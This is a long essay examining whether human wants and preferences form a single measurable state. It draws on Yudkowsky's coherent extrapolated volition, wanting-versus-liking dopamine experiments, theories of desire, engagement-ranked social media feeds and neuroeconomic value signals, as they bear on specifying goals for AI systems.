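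This example is weaker than it looks. A commenter on *Secrets of the eliminati* pointed out that leaving a burning building is easy and almost certain to work, while cryonics is expensive and may well fail, so one steady dislike of death could explain both choices. People also respond to information in a way the robot does not. Fred will probably stop running if someone explains that the fire is a hologram, but the robot keeps shooting however much its intelligent module learns about projectors. The simplest step of Yudkowsky's procedure, from box A to box B, requires only that Fred's choices change with information in this way.

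Alexander ended the series with a substitute for preferences. In *Tendencies in reflective equilibrium*, Bob recommends ten years in jail for a homeless man who stole $1,000. Later, having forgotten this, he recommends five years for a hedge fund manager who stole $1,000,000. An equation with terms for the thief's wealth and how recently Bob has eaten could predict his sentences, but Bob would be horrified if someone called it his preference. If he sees his two answers side by side, he will probably say he was prejudiced and change one. Alexander thinks the nearest thing to a preference is a tendency in reflective equilibrium, one that a person still endorses after weighing it against his other tendencies. This is very close to what Yudkowsky's fifth step does for Fred, so Alexander's doubts about preferences are at least as much a reason to extrapolate as a reason not to.

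### What the procedure takes from Fred's brain

How much damage eliminativism does depends on what the AI system looks for in Fred. It might look for stored propositions such as "the diamond is in box A", delete the false ones and insert true ones. The arguments against sentence-like beliefs directly threaten this approach. If human memory works like the small network that Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained, no separate part of Fred's brain stores that proposition. Many different adjustments to his whole brain would make him say "box B", and they would affect his other judgments differently, so "Fred with that one mistake corrected" would describe many possible versions of him.

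But nobody has to edit Fred. Yudkowsky's list of ways to help him includes opening the boxes and letting him look. An AI system could model how Fred would respond if he looked, and take as its input his dispositions to judge and choose, meaning what he would say and do in various circumstances. People plainly have such dispositions, so the procedure still works on this reading. It extrapolates a pattern in Fred's judgments, of the kind that Dennett counted as real.

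A comment beneath *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes extrapolation as asking some system that a person would like to answer for her what she wants, rather than guessing her aim from her behaviour and pursuing it more efficiently. Another commenter replied with a robot that, when asked, says it would defer to a wiser version of itself, then goes back to shooting blue things and breaks down when asked to explain further. Being disposed to give one good answer is evidently not enough, and the answers have to hold up under further questions, as most people's do up to a point.

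The dispositional reading has more trouble with Steve. To say that hatred was Fred's real reason, and concern for others a rationalisation, is to say which motive moved him, and dispositions may not settle that, as Clouseau's case showed. Yudkowsky's other test, modelling a less hateful Fred, needs only dispositions. If hatred was Fred's only motive, the less hateful Fred will not approve of the murder, as expected. If Fred would also have killed Steve out of concern for others, the less hateful Fred will still approve, and the AI system will have no ground for leaving the murder out at this step.

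The input that requires the fewest assumptions is whatever brain process produces reflection. The system would simulate Fred's brain, give it evidence, arguments, company and time, and record its verdicts. Fred has a brain, and something happens in it when he thinks things over, even if neuroscientists never find a use for "belief" or "desire". The procedure can therefore still be carried out on this reading too, but it extrapolates the future output of a physical process. There may be no further fact about what Fred wants that would make that output right or wrong.

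That makes it hard to say which simulations are simulations of Fred's reflection. Yudkowsky joked that he could imagine replacing Fred with a potted plant, decode the waving of its leaves, and call that extrapolating Fred's volition. A realistic case is a simulated Fred who changes his mind after a blow to the head. We would ordinarily exclude him because he hasn't learned anything. Learning means coming to have true beliefs for good reasons. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on a website Yudkowsky wrote for, even phrases like "know more" seem complicated and value-laden. An eliminativist could instead list the permitted inputs, such as observation, conversation and sleep, and exclude everything else. That seems workable, but the designers would be choosing the list. And if the eliminativist holds that nothing has content at all, there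 are no truths for the simulated Fred to learn, and the procedure fails however it is interpreted.

### Rescuing "want"

Yudkowsky never expected everyday categories to match the brain exactly. He remarked in the 2004 paper that human psychology doesn't run on utility functions, and he later developed a general answer to such mismatches. The mismatches are a version of what de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems*, called an ontological crisis. An agent may define its goal in terms of its ontology, meaning its model of what the world contains. If it adopts a better model, the goal may no longer be well defined, and the agent cannot plan until it resolves this.

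Yudkowsky's answer is to "rescue" the goal. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* gives the example of people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Yudkowsky thinks they should by default value the moving particles, because that is what warmth was all along, rather than despair that the universe contains no warmth of the kind they had imagined. If they had lumped together the heat of a fire and the heat of chilli peppers, they would also have to decide whether both still matter to them.

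Suppose instead that they believed warmth was a fluid called caloric, and had built a moral theory around the fluid. If scientists then found that caloric doesn't exist, it would be silly to look for the nearest substitute, which might be electricity. Yudkowsky would have the believers "rewind" to the feelings they had about warm things before the theory, and work out again what those feelings should attach to. The healer who was told to drive out demons could rewind in the same way.

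Arbital's essay lists wanting among the things that may need rescue, because experiments show that people's preferences can be circular. Someone might choose onions over pineapple on her pizza, pineapple over mushrooms, and mushrooms over onions. We could still help her by letting her choose from all three at once, giving her the one she would enjoy most, or asking what she would like us to do once she understands that her choices go in a circle. We could also make sure the pizza isn't poisonous. Serving a fourth topping she likes less than any of these would not be helpful.

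This is a good answer to despair because it shows that someone who stops believing in desires can still care about helping people. It does less to settle what counts as helping them, since the sensible options may lead to serving different pizzas. Yudkowsky also presents the rescue as a recommendation, not a discovery. He grants that someone who stopped caring about warmth altogether would be as consistent as someone who came to value moving particles.

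Around 2010 one participant in these discussions proposed treating CEV as a problem in applied neuroscience. Researchers would study brains and behaviour to extract the procedure by which people actually make decisions, and would have a draft of what an AI should value well before anyone built a very powerful one. The same person later observed that hardly anyone had tried this, and that proposals had shifted towards trusting a powerful AI to work out the structure of the human mind. Doing the neuroscience first would address the worry about Aristotle's aeroplane, because the designers would learn the right physics before building. But if neuroscientists found several decision procedures in one head, they would still have to say which counted as the person's values. Luke Muehlhauser's suggestion that the brain might contain a "hidden utility function" is one attempt to do so.

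### Which process to run forward

Yudkowsky thought Fred would need years of teaching before he could specify an AI, and that Freds with different possible histories would probably specify different ones. Bob's case shows how this could happen on a small scale. When he sees that his two prison sentences conflict, he can raise one or lower the other, and his choice may depend on which thief he thought about first. A commenter beneath *Tendencies in reflective equilibrium* proposed a stricter standard of consistency, under which Bob's judgments should also match those of a copy who met the same cases in a different order.

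Magnus Vinding (2018), in *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, argued that extrapolation cannot be precise even for one person. A brain holds far too little information to contain answers to every future dilemma, so there is nothing definite in it to extrapolate. He said that calling this process "idealising" someone's preferences is like calling human DNA an idealisation of our ancestors' DNA, which simply changed with whatever happened to it. The argument from storage seems too quick, because a child who has learned to add has no stored answer to most sums but would reach one definite answer if she worked carefully. Vinding's other evidence is more troubling. He gave up classical utilitarianism for negative utilitarianism, which gives priority to reducing suffering, after encountering a modest number of new arguments. If so little can reverse a person's view of ethics, the choice of what to show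 the simulated Fred, and when, may decide the outcome.

Yudkowsky's measure of spread handles part of this problem. Where the possible Freds disagree, the system should leave the question for people to decide. But two versions of the procedure might give firm answers that conflict. Yudkowsky acknowledged in the 2004 paper that different acceptable starting definitions might settle into different final ones, each self-consistent.

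The step that corrects false beliefs shows how much the results can depend on such details. Some people came to oppose slavery partly because they believed that God had created all souls equal. If there is no God, a procedure that removes the false belief and every conclusion people drew from it may also remove their opposition to slavery. A procedure that leaves their moral convictions alone keeps that opposition, along with any cruel convictions they held. Arbital's essay offers the option of letting one person look at the results and choose, but gives the objection that ancient Greeks might have rejected a future in which people cared too little about glorious death in battle.

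Someone who believes in desires could at least ask which of these results is closer to what people wanted. An eliminativist who relies on the brain process can only ask which procedure people would endorse. Their answer would depend on how much they knew and how long they had thought about it.

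## Wanting and liking: whether desire is one state

An AI system that looked inside Fred's brain for what he wants might find more than one state. Someone who wants tea usually tries to get some and enjoys it when it comes. We ordinarily treat the effort and the enjoyment as signs of one state, a desire for tea, so we guess how much people will enjoy something from how hard they work for it. Most neuroscientists made the same assumption until experiments on rats gave them reason to doubt it.

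### Rats that liked sugar but would not eat

The experiments concerned dopamine, a chemical that some brain cells use to signal to others. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that in the 1980s he and most of his colleagues believed dopamine produced pleasure. If so, a rat without dopamine should no longer enjoy sugar.

To test this, Berridge needed a sign of enjoyment that did not depend on effort. Inferring that a rat enjoys sugar because it presses a lever to get it would assume that wanting and liking go together, which was the point in question. He used the rats' reactions to taste. Human babies lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one. Rats similarly stick out their tongues and lick their paws when they taste sugar, and gape when they taste quinine. Berridge and his colleagues pumped the liquid into each rat's mouth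 through a thin tube, so that the rat reacted to a taste it had done nothing to get.

*Taste reactivity analysis of 6-hydroxydopamine-induced aphagia* (1989) reported the first results. After a toxin destroyed much of their dopamine, the rats stopped eating and drinking, but their reactions to tastes were essentially unchanged. These rats had kept about 15% of their dopamine, which might have been enough for pleasure, so Berridge and Terry Robinson repeated the experiment with heavier losses. They gave the toxin to 28 rats and a harmless injection to ten others, fed the poisoned rats by stomach tube, and analysed only the 12 that refused all food throughout the tests. Eight of these had lost over 98% of the dopamine in the neostriatum, a region involved in movement and reward. Three of the eight had lost about 99% or more both there and in the neighbouring nucleus accumbens. In slow-motion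 video, the depleted rats reacted to sugar at least as positively as the healthy ones, and more positively to a strong solution than to a weak one. Only three rats had the heaviest losses, but the larger groups gave the same result.

Berridge and Robinson tested whether the rats' facial reactions were only a reflex. A rat whose brainstem has been cut off from its forebrain still gapes at bitter tastes, but it can no longer learn to gape at a sweet one that has made it ill. They therefore gave their rats a new sweet drink followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats sick. After three pairings, the rats without dopamine gaped at the drink as much as the healthy rats did. Diazepam (Valium), which makes food more palatable to rats, also increased their positive reactions to sweetness. The rats without dopamine could still come to like or dislike a taste, but they would have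 starved without tube feeding, even with cereal within reach.

Raising dopamine made animals eat more but still did not increase the signs of pleasure. Electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, which activates dopamine pathways among others, made rats eat avidly, but their faces showed no more enjoyment and, if anything, more disgust. Mice with a mutation that keeps dopamine high pursued a sweet reward more eagerly without reacting to it more positively. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a review of this work, reports that animals with raised dopamine run faster towards sweet rewards and work harder for food, and that blocking dopamine makes them work less. Opioids, by contrast, do affect enjoyment. Morphine increases positive reactions to sugar, and *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* maps a small brain area where injecting an opioid has the same effect.

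Berridge and Robinson call what dopamine supplies "wanting" and what the faces show "liking". "Wanting" is the pull that a reward, or a cue for one, exerts on an animal. They put the word in quotation marks because, as *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* notes, this pull need not involve a conscious goal, whereas everyday wanting often does.

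But some evidence suggests that dopamine affects liking too. Rats lick a sugar solution in bursts, and the bursts get shorter when experimenters dilute the sugar. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* reports that drugs blocking one type of dopamine receptor also shorten the bursts, as if the sugar tasted weaker. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* replies that a rat must approach a spout and choose to drink, so its licking reflects pursuit as well as enjoyment. This seems reasonable, but it works only if facial expressions are a purer measure of enjoyment, and the main reason to think they are is the lithium experiment.

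On a rival account, dopamine produces neither pleasure nor "wanting". According to *Putting desire on a budget*, John Salamone found that changing dopamine does not alter which food an animal prefers when the food is free. When the preferred food takes work, more dopamine makes the animal do more of the work. Dopamine may therefore control how much effort the animal will make rather than how attractive it finds the food. The dispute matters more to neuroscientists than to a designer who infers desire from behaviour, because on either account an animal's effort can change while its enjoyment stays the same.

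### Addiction

In later human studies, drugs that suppress dopamine reduced how much people said they wanted a reward but not how much they said they liked it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who lack dopamine, rate sugar and milkshakes as highly as other people do, even when they make little effort to get them.

In 1993, Robinson and Berridge used the distinction to explain addiction. Some effects of a drug grow with repeated use, which pharmacologists call sensitisation. They proposed that repeated drug use sensitises the dopamine system in vulnerable people, so that for months or years it reacts more strongly to the drug and to anything associated with it. Since dopamine, on this theory, produces "wanting" and not "liking", the "wanting" grows while the pleasure stays the same or fades. A former user who walks past the house where he used to buy may feel a sudden urge long after withdrawal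 is over, even if he no longer expects to enjoy the drug.

Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, say that evidence gathered since the theory was proposed has strengthened it. In a study that followed drinkers for ten years, those who became addicted wanted alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. Up to 45% of Parkinson's patients on one class of dopamine drug may develop strong new urges, which sometimes lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or binge eating. Some crave the medication itself, though they don't necessarily like it more than other patients do. The Parkinson's cases are probably the best evidence in humans, because the urges begin after doctors alter the patients' dopamine system.

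Two of the experiments they describe are a particular problem for anyone who infers desires from behaviour. In one, cocaine users could press either of two buttons for an infusion. One day, one button delivered salt water and the other a dose of cocaine too small for them to notice. The users said that both buttons delivered salt water and were worthless, but they pressed the cocaine button more often. If they had pressed it 73% of the time, the choice model that reward models rely on would have put cocaine 1 unit of reward ahead, although the users noticed no difference. In the other experiment, researchers stimulated the amygdala of rats whenever the rats met an electrified rod. Rats normally avoid such a rod after one or two shocks, but these rats repeatedly came back to touch it, and climbed over a barrier to reach it.

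Robinson and Berridge are reviewing their own theory, so their verdict is not neutral, but they do report their critics' objections. Some researchers think that people with addictions take drugs mainly to escape withdrawal or distress. Others emphasise habit or poor self-control, and a few deny that addiction is ever compulsive, since people with addictions plan, delay and respond to incentives. Robinson and Berridge accept that all of these factors contribute, and that they may fully explain many people's drug use. Only 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted. On compulsion, they reply that an intense urge does not make someone act contrary to choice but "distorts the mechanisms of choice and carries choice with it". If they are right, people's most consistent choices are poor evidence of what they would enjoy. Recordings of single neurons that track an option's value while an animal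 chooses may not settle whether that value measures how strongly the animal wants the option or how much it would enjoy it.

### Pain that does not bother people

Philosophers had already found a similar split in pain. Some patients on morphine say that their pain is still there but no longer bothers them, an effect researchers call reactive dissociation. In a 1978 essay on whether a computer could feel pain, Daniel Dennett argued that such reports expose a conflict in the everyday concept of pain. People ordinarily think that nobody can be wrong about being in pain, and also that pain is unpleasant by its nature. If the patients are right, some pain isn't unpleasant, and if they are wrong, people can be mistaken about being in pain. Dennett concluded that nothing is pain as people ordinarily conceive of it, because no state could meet all the requirements of that concept.

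In *The Myth of Pain* (1999), Valerie Hardcastle argued that the brain handles pain through so many processes that no one thing matches the everyday idea. Ramsey objects that, despite her title, this shows only that pain is more complicated than people think, which seems right. Dennett's case may also be less drastic than it sounds, since people could give up the claim that pain is always unpleasant and go on talking about pain, just as they went on talking about light after giving up false beliefs about it. Still, patients who feel pain but don't mind it matter to the design of an AI system that controls a morphine pump. If the system is instructed to get rid of pain, it will keep raising the dose for someone who is already comfortable, whereas it will stop if it is instructed to keep the patient from minding.

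### What philosophers make of the split

If pursuit and pleasure can occur separately, which of them is desire? The most common view among philosophers is that desires are dispositions to act, which suggests that desire is pursuit. But Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he passes, though he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. The man has the disposition, but he does not seem to want the radios on.

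Timothy Schroeder, and later Nomy Arpaly and Schroeder together, avoided this problem by identifying desire with a brain mechanism. On their view, wanting something consists in the brain's treating it as a reward, meaning something that drives a particular kind of learning. The brain's reward system compares the reward it receives with the reward it predicted, and the difference is the learning signal. If Anna's brain predicts 3 units of reward from a new café's coffee and receives 5, the signal is +2, and she becomes more likely to go there again. Desire would then reduce to this mechanism, as water reduces to H2O. Action and pleasure would be typical effects of desire, but someone could have a desire without either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) remarks that this is likely to seem outlandish to anyone who goes by the ordinary concept alone.

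In *Is "desire" a natural kind term?* (2005), the philosopher Neil Sinhababu, blogging as Neil the Ethical Werewolf, turned that reaction into the main objection to Schroeder. He imagined beings who cannot be trained by rewards because they are born knowing everything humans have to learn to do. They pursue things, and are pleased when they get them and disappointed when they don't. He also imagined creatures whose reward system works as ours does but only strengthens their involuntary tics, so that they never do anything in order to get something else. On Schroeder's theory, the creatures with tics have desires and the untrainable beings have none, when it should surely be the other way round. Schroeder could reply that "desire" refers to whatever explains human action, as "water" refers to the stuff in our lakes, and that intuitions about imaginary beings count for little. But then we learn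 less from the theory about what people meant by "want".

*The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober 2024) raises a problem for the view that people desire whatever their brains treat as a reward on receipt. Marge finds the thought of frog legs disgusting, tries them to please her host and loves them. On that view, she seems to have wanted frog legs all along. Pober would identify desire with expected reward instead. This matters for addiction, which Arpaly and Schroeder think makes the brain expect too much reward from a drug without changing what the person really desires. On their view, an AI system that kept an addict supplied would not be satisfying his desires, but on Pober's it apparently would. Berridge doubts that the dopamine system computes reward at all.

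Goldman (2017), in *What desires are, and are not*, thinks psychology can keep the concept of desire without reducing it to anything in the brain. He defines desire by a cluster of features that together make a clear case, though no single one is necessary or sufficient. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, someone who wants tea tends to make some, feels an urge to, finds the thought of it pleasant, keeps thinking about it and judges it a good idea. A person with a severe addiction may have the urge and the thoughts without the judgment, and the cocaine users who pressed the button showed few of the features besides pressing it. On Goldman's account, neither is a clear case of desire, which seems right.

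If the features normally occur together, a designer can use any of them as a measure. The account doesn't tell her which to follow if they don't, which is when she most needs guidance. The philosopher Paul Griffiths would go further and have science drop any term that turns out to cover more than one kind, as Machery would drop "concept". Goldman could fairly reply that psychologists can go on talking about desire even if it isn't one kind, just as gardeners talk about weeds.

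Peter Carruthers divides desire as well as belief into different kinds of state. In *Pleasure and Desire*, he argues that a felt desire represents an action or outcome with some pleasure built into it. When someone deciding whether to go swimming imagines the water, her brain responds to the image with a degree of pleasure, which becomes part of how she represents the swim. Since the pleasure is a rough magnitude and is not sentence-like, he concludes that desires are not propositional attitudes. He also thinks that desires can be right or wrong, because pleasure represents what is good for the organism in the evolutionary sense and can misrepresent it.

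Goals differ from both wanting and liking. Carruthers's *The Will* calls intentions "cold" because they have no feeling of their own, though people can feel good about keeping to them. A student's intention to study for a test is cold, while her desire to play a video game is felt. The balance between such states shifts with age and tiredness, so after a sleepless night she may well play the game. If she tells an AI system to help her do what she wants, the instruction is ambiguous, much as it would be if desire were a fragmented kind. The system could find the textbook or load the game, and what she did that morning would not show which she meant.

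In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Smithies agrees that pleasure explains desire but holds that desires are still propositional attitudes. On his view, to want one's love to be returned is to be disposed to take pleasure in imagining that it is, and what one imagines is a proposition. This makes Carruthers's break with tradition look smaller than he suggests. The rats that pursue the electrified rod are a more serious difficulty, because it gives them only pain. Either they have no desire for it or the pleasure is hard to find. Carruthers allows that desires include an automatic urge to act as well as pleasure, so he could say that the rats have only the urge. He could also say that the rod seems pleasant from a distance and hurts on contact, but this would be hard to check in a rat.

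None of these accounts makes "desire" a term that refers to nothing, like "demon". In *Why Hunger is not a Desire*, Butlin (2017) also distinguishes desires from basic drives, such as the drive for food, because experiments on learning show that the two influence action in different ways.

### Feeds ranked by engagement

Social media companies use AI systems to choose which posts each user sees, and they usually train these systems on engagement, such as clicks, replies and time spent. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan asked what would happen if a company wanted to benefit its users but could observe only their engagement. In their model, a user has an impulsive system and a reflective system. The impulsive system can keep her scrolling whether or not she would choose to continue on reflection.

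A simplified version with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose that a visit to the site is worth 10 units to Anna's reflective side, mostly because she catches up with friends at the start, and that each post she looks at takes away 1 unit in lost time. After each post, her impulsive side moves on to another with probability p, so she looks at 1/(1 − p) posts on average.

| p | Average number of posts | Value of the visit to her reflective side |
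|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 |

If a platform makes its posts more tempting and so raises p from 0.5 to 0.9, its engagement grows fivefold while the value to Anna falls to zero. If it raises p any further, her reflective side does better by deleting the app, and engagement drops to zero without warning. But if the platform finds more posts that her reflective side values, engagement and value can rise together. Kleinberg and his co-authors conclude that more engagement can mean a better or a worse outcome for users, depending on how the platform changed the content. Their model shows that this is possible, but not how often it happens.

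In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues audited Twitter's ranking algorithm. In February 2023 they recruited about 800 users and compared the posts that the algorithm ranked highest for each of them with the latest posts from accounts they followed. Among political posts, 62% of the algorithm's selection expressed anger, against 52% of the latest posts, and 46% expressed hostility to the other political side, against 38%. Users said that the algorithm's political posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer those posts to the latest ones, though across all topics they slightly preferred the algorithm's selection. The audit shows that a system can get better at attracting replies and clicks while choosing political posts that users would not ask for, but not that ranking by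 engagement always fails people.

Milli and her colleagues also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced the anger and hostility, but it may also have shown people more posts that agreed with their own side. So what people say they want is also a flawed measure, but it is a closer one for a designer who wants to measure what users approve of.

Neither study provides evidence about dopamine. Nobody measured Twitter users' brains, and the model's arithmetic would be the same whether its impulsive system stood for habit, boredom or a sensitised dopamine system. There may still be a connection, because rats are more strongly attracted to a cue that is followed by a reward half the time than to one that always is, and a feed in which the next post may or may not be good is a little like such a cue. But someone who replies to an infuriating post may simply want to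 argue, and may say so if asked.

Approval is also different from "liking". Anna may enjoy every minute of reading celebrity gossip and still wish the site would stop showing it to her, or she may approve of a long article about pensions and not enjoy it. A company could ask her about enjoyment while she reads and about approval afterwards. Her memory of how much she enjoyed it might differ from both. If the answers conflict, the instruction to give her what she wants does not determine which to follow.

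## One value signal for every choice: the neuroeconomic case for a single kind of preference

Anna may enjoy an article that she doesn't approve of reading, but she still has to choose between the article and a cup of coffee. Many neuroscientists think that the brain makes such choices by giving each option a number, called its subjective value, and taking the option with the higher number. According to the common currency hypothesis, the brain values coffee, articles, money and everything else on one scale. If that is true, "preference" may refer to a single measurable quantity in the brain, much as "light" refers to electromagnetic radiation, and a designer could make that quantity an AI system's objective.

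Economists had long used such a number, which they call utility, without making any claim about brains. Milton Friedman compared a person making choices to an expert billiards player, who plays as if he had worked out the geometry, although he hasn't. Hayden and Niv (2021) write in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that economists mostly make only this "as if" claim. Neuroeconomists, who combine economic theory with recordings of brain activity, have generally assumed that the brain actually calculates utility.

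### What a drink is worth to a monkey

In *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value* (2006), Padoa-Schioppa and Assad looked for this value signal in monkeys. They recorded from 931 cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobe just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between different amounts of two drinks, such as water and Kool-Aid. A monkey cannot report how much it values a drink, so they inferred this from its choices.

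The philosopher Daniel Hartner explains the method with an example in *From desire to subjective value* (2014). A monkey chooses one unit of A over one, two or three units of B, but chooses six or ten units of B over one unit of A. It is indifferent between one A and four Bs. One A is therefore worth about four Bs to this monkey, so if one B has a subjective value of 1, one A has a subjective value of 4. If value also grows in proportion to the amount, two As are worth 8 and the monkey should prefer them to six Bs.

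The 4 is an exchange rate between A and B. We cannot tell from it whether the monkey loves A or merely finds B dull, and we cannot compare it with another monkey's 4, because that monkey might care much less about drinks in general.

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad then checked whether any cells followed these values, and found three relevant types. An offer value cell followed the value of one of the drinks on offer, whether or not the monkey chose it. A chosen value cell followed the value of whichever drink the monkey chose. A taste cell responded to one particular drink, regardless of the amount. The table shows the values that such cells would follow for the monkey in the example, not their firing rates.

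| Offer | Monkey takes | Offer value cell for A | Offer value cell for B | Chosen value cell | Taste cell for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A or 3B | A | 4 | 3 | 4 | active |
| 1A or 6B | B | 4 | 6 | 6 | quiet |
| 2A or 6B | A | 8 | 6 | 8 | active |

The chosen value cells are the best evidence for a common currency, because their activity rose from 4 to 6 to 8 while the drink changed from A to B and back. Their activity also did not depend on which side a drink appeared on or which way the monkey had to move its eyes to get it. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad concluded that the monkeys were choosing between goods, not movements.

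### Whether the alternatives change the signal

A cell's activity might reflect only that a drink is the better of the two on offer, as an earlier experiment by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz had suggested. The cells they recorded in monkeys responded weakly to an option when the alternative was better, and strongly to the same option when the alternative was worse.

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, recorded from 557 cells while monkeys chose between pairs of juices. The trials mixed choices of A against B, B against C and C against A. The cells' responses to a juice were largely the same whichever juice was the alternative. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) explains the result with the example of a restaurant menu, in which the cells would respond to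 steak in the same way whether the other dish was salmon or lobster.

This would help explain why the monkeys' choices were transitive, meaning that a monkey that preferred A to B and B to C also preferred A to C. A single scale also requires that if one A is worth four Bs and one B is worth two Cs, then one A is worth eight Cs. Hartner makes the stronger claim that transitivity is possible only if the neurons put each good on one common scale. That seems too strong, since a monkey with a fixed ranking of drinks and no numerical values would also choose transitively between single units.

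### Money, faces and food

Brain imaging in people covers more kinds of good than the monkey's three juices, though it measures blood oxygen across huge numbers of cells. Lukasz Walasek and Gordon Brown reject the common currency hypothesis but summarise the evidence for it in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023). Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, near the middle of the underside of the frontal lobes, and in the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex rises with amounts of money, the pleasantness of smells and tastes, the attractiveness of faces and the beauty of landscapes. When people traded money for the sight of attractive faces, activity in one part of this area tracked their exchange rate. This is the closest human counterpart to the monkey's four units of B. Researchers usually cite works such as a 2013 meta-analysis by Oscar Bartra, Joseph McGuire and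 Joseph Kable and a 2012 review by Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher as evidence for such a signal.

These results show that one region responds to many kinds of good, as the hypothesis predicts. But imaging cannot easily distinguish one population of cells that responds to the value of both money and faces from two neighboring populations that each respond to one. The match between species is also rough. Petracca (2022), in *The utility of goods or actions?*, notes that researchers often treat the orbitofrontal cortex studied in monkeys and the ventromedial region studied in people as the same area, although the two belong to different brain networks and communicate little.

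### Interfering with the signal

Brain activity that rises and falls with value might play no part in the choice. To test this, Ballesta and colleagues (2020), in *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, electrically stimulated the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys, which biased their choices. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022) reports that weak stimulation can disrupt the comparison while leaving the offer values unchanged. A monkey that was indifferent between one A and four Bs should still be indifferent under this stimulation, but it would choose less consistently between one A and three Bs.

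Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, found the same groups of cells in mice. When they switched off the area with light, the mice's exchange rates between juices changed erratically. But *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports no effect from switching off a different part of the orbitofrontal cortex, and *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* describes the results of damaging or silencing the region as conflicting. Its introduction also lists three other brain regions that have value signals and where interference changes decisions. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, point out that animals don't need the region to choose between rewards they have already experienced. They suggest that it represents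 the structure of a task, which an animal uses to predict outcomes, including their value.

The stimulation experiments make it very hard to dismiss the signal as a by-product. They are weaker evidence that the signal is a common currency, because stimulating cells that ranked the options or directed the monkey's attention might also bias its choices.

### Choosing without a number

Marginal Revolution's *Does economic value reside in the brain?* (2020) quotes the prepublication abstract of Hayden and Niv's paper, which proposed the alternative "that value is not represented in the brain". The published version makes the weaker claim that the brain can compute values when it needs to, but does not do so by default, on a single scale, in order to choose.

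Part of their argument is that people often don't need a value to make a choice. Someone offered an orange or a car can choose according to whether she is thirsty or has to travel. Someone looking for a flat could combine price, size and location into one score for each flat, or just take the cheapest, or the one that is best on most of these attributes. In laboratory studies, people tend to compare all the options on one attribute before moving to the next, which fits these shortcuts better than it fits scoring each option.

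The shortcuts matter to a designer because some of them produce choices that no set of scores could. Suppose that flat X ranks first on price, second on size and third on location. Flat Y ranks third, first and second, and flat Z ranks second, third and first. A person who compares two flats at a time and picks the one that ranks higher on more criteria will choose Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z. To match these choices, a reward function inferred by an AI system would have to score Y above X, Z above Y and X above Z, which is impossible.

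Hayden and Niv also explain how value signals could appear in a brain that does not compute value. When a swarm of bees needs a new home, scouts inspect possible sites, which differ in roughly 20 ways that matter. Each scout roughly assesses three or four of these and advertises the site if it seems good enough. The sites then compete for supporters until one wins. A researcher who counted supporters would find that the number correlated with the quality of the site, although no bee had worked out a site's overall value. Something similar might happen among neurons.

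They suggest that animals may instead learn what to do without learning what each option is worth. In their example, four actions lead to 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A learner that strengthens any action that turns out better than expected may end with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It always gets three drops, the most available, but its strengths don't show that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

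Stefano Palminteri and colleagues found a pattern like this in people. Their participants learned which of two options was more likely to bring a reward, and separately which of two others was less likely to bring a penalty. When they later had to choose between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the penalising ones, they tended to pick the penalising one, which had been the right answer in its own pair. A system that inferred rewards from these later choices would conclude that people value a chance of losing more than a chance of winning.

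Most orbitofrontal cells do not follow value, and in some the activity falls as value rises. Erin Rich and Joni Wallis showed monkeys pictures that stood for 0.05, 0.10, 0.18 or 0.30 ml of juice and could tell from the activity which amount was on offer. Hayden and Niv reply that the cells may only have distinguished four familiar outcomes. If the cells encoded value in a common currency, the values should add, so two new pictures worth 0.05 ml each should together produce about the same activity as one picture worth 0.10 ml. They knew of no study that had tested this. Their explanation works well for experiments with three or four options, but it seems less natural for the cells Padoa-Schioppa and Assad recorded, whose activity followed value across many combinations of drink and amount.

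### How the signal rescales, and where the dispute stands

Defenders accept that the cells' activity depends on context in one respect. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* describes how offer value cells adjust to the range of values available. Suppose a cell can raise its activity by at most 20 spikes a second. If the largest offer is one A, worth 4, each unit of value adds 5 spikes and one A adds 20. If the experimenter starts to offer two As as well, the range doubles, so each unit adds 2.5 spikes and one A adds 10. A monkey whose brain compared raw firing rates would then accept two Bs in place of one A, instead of the four it required before.

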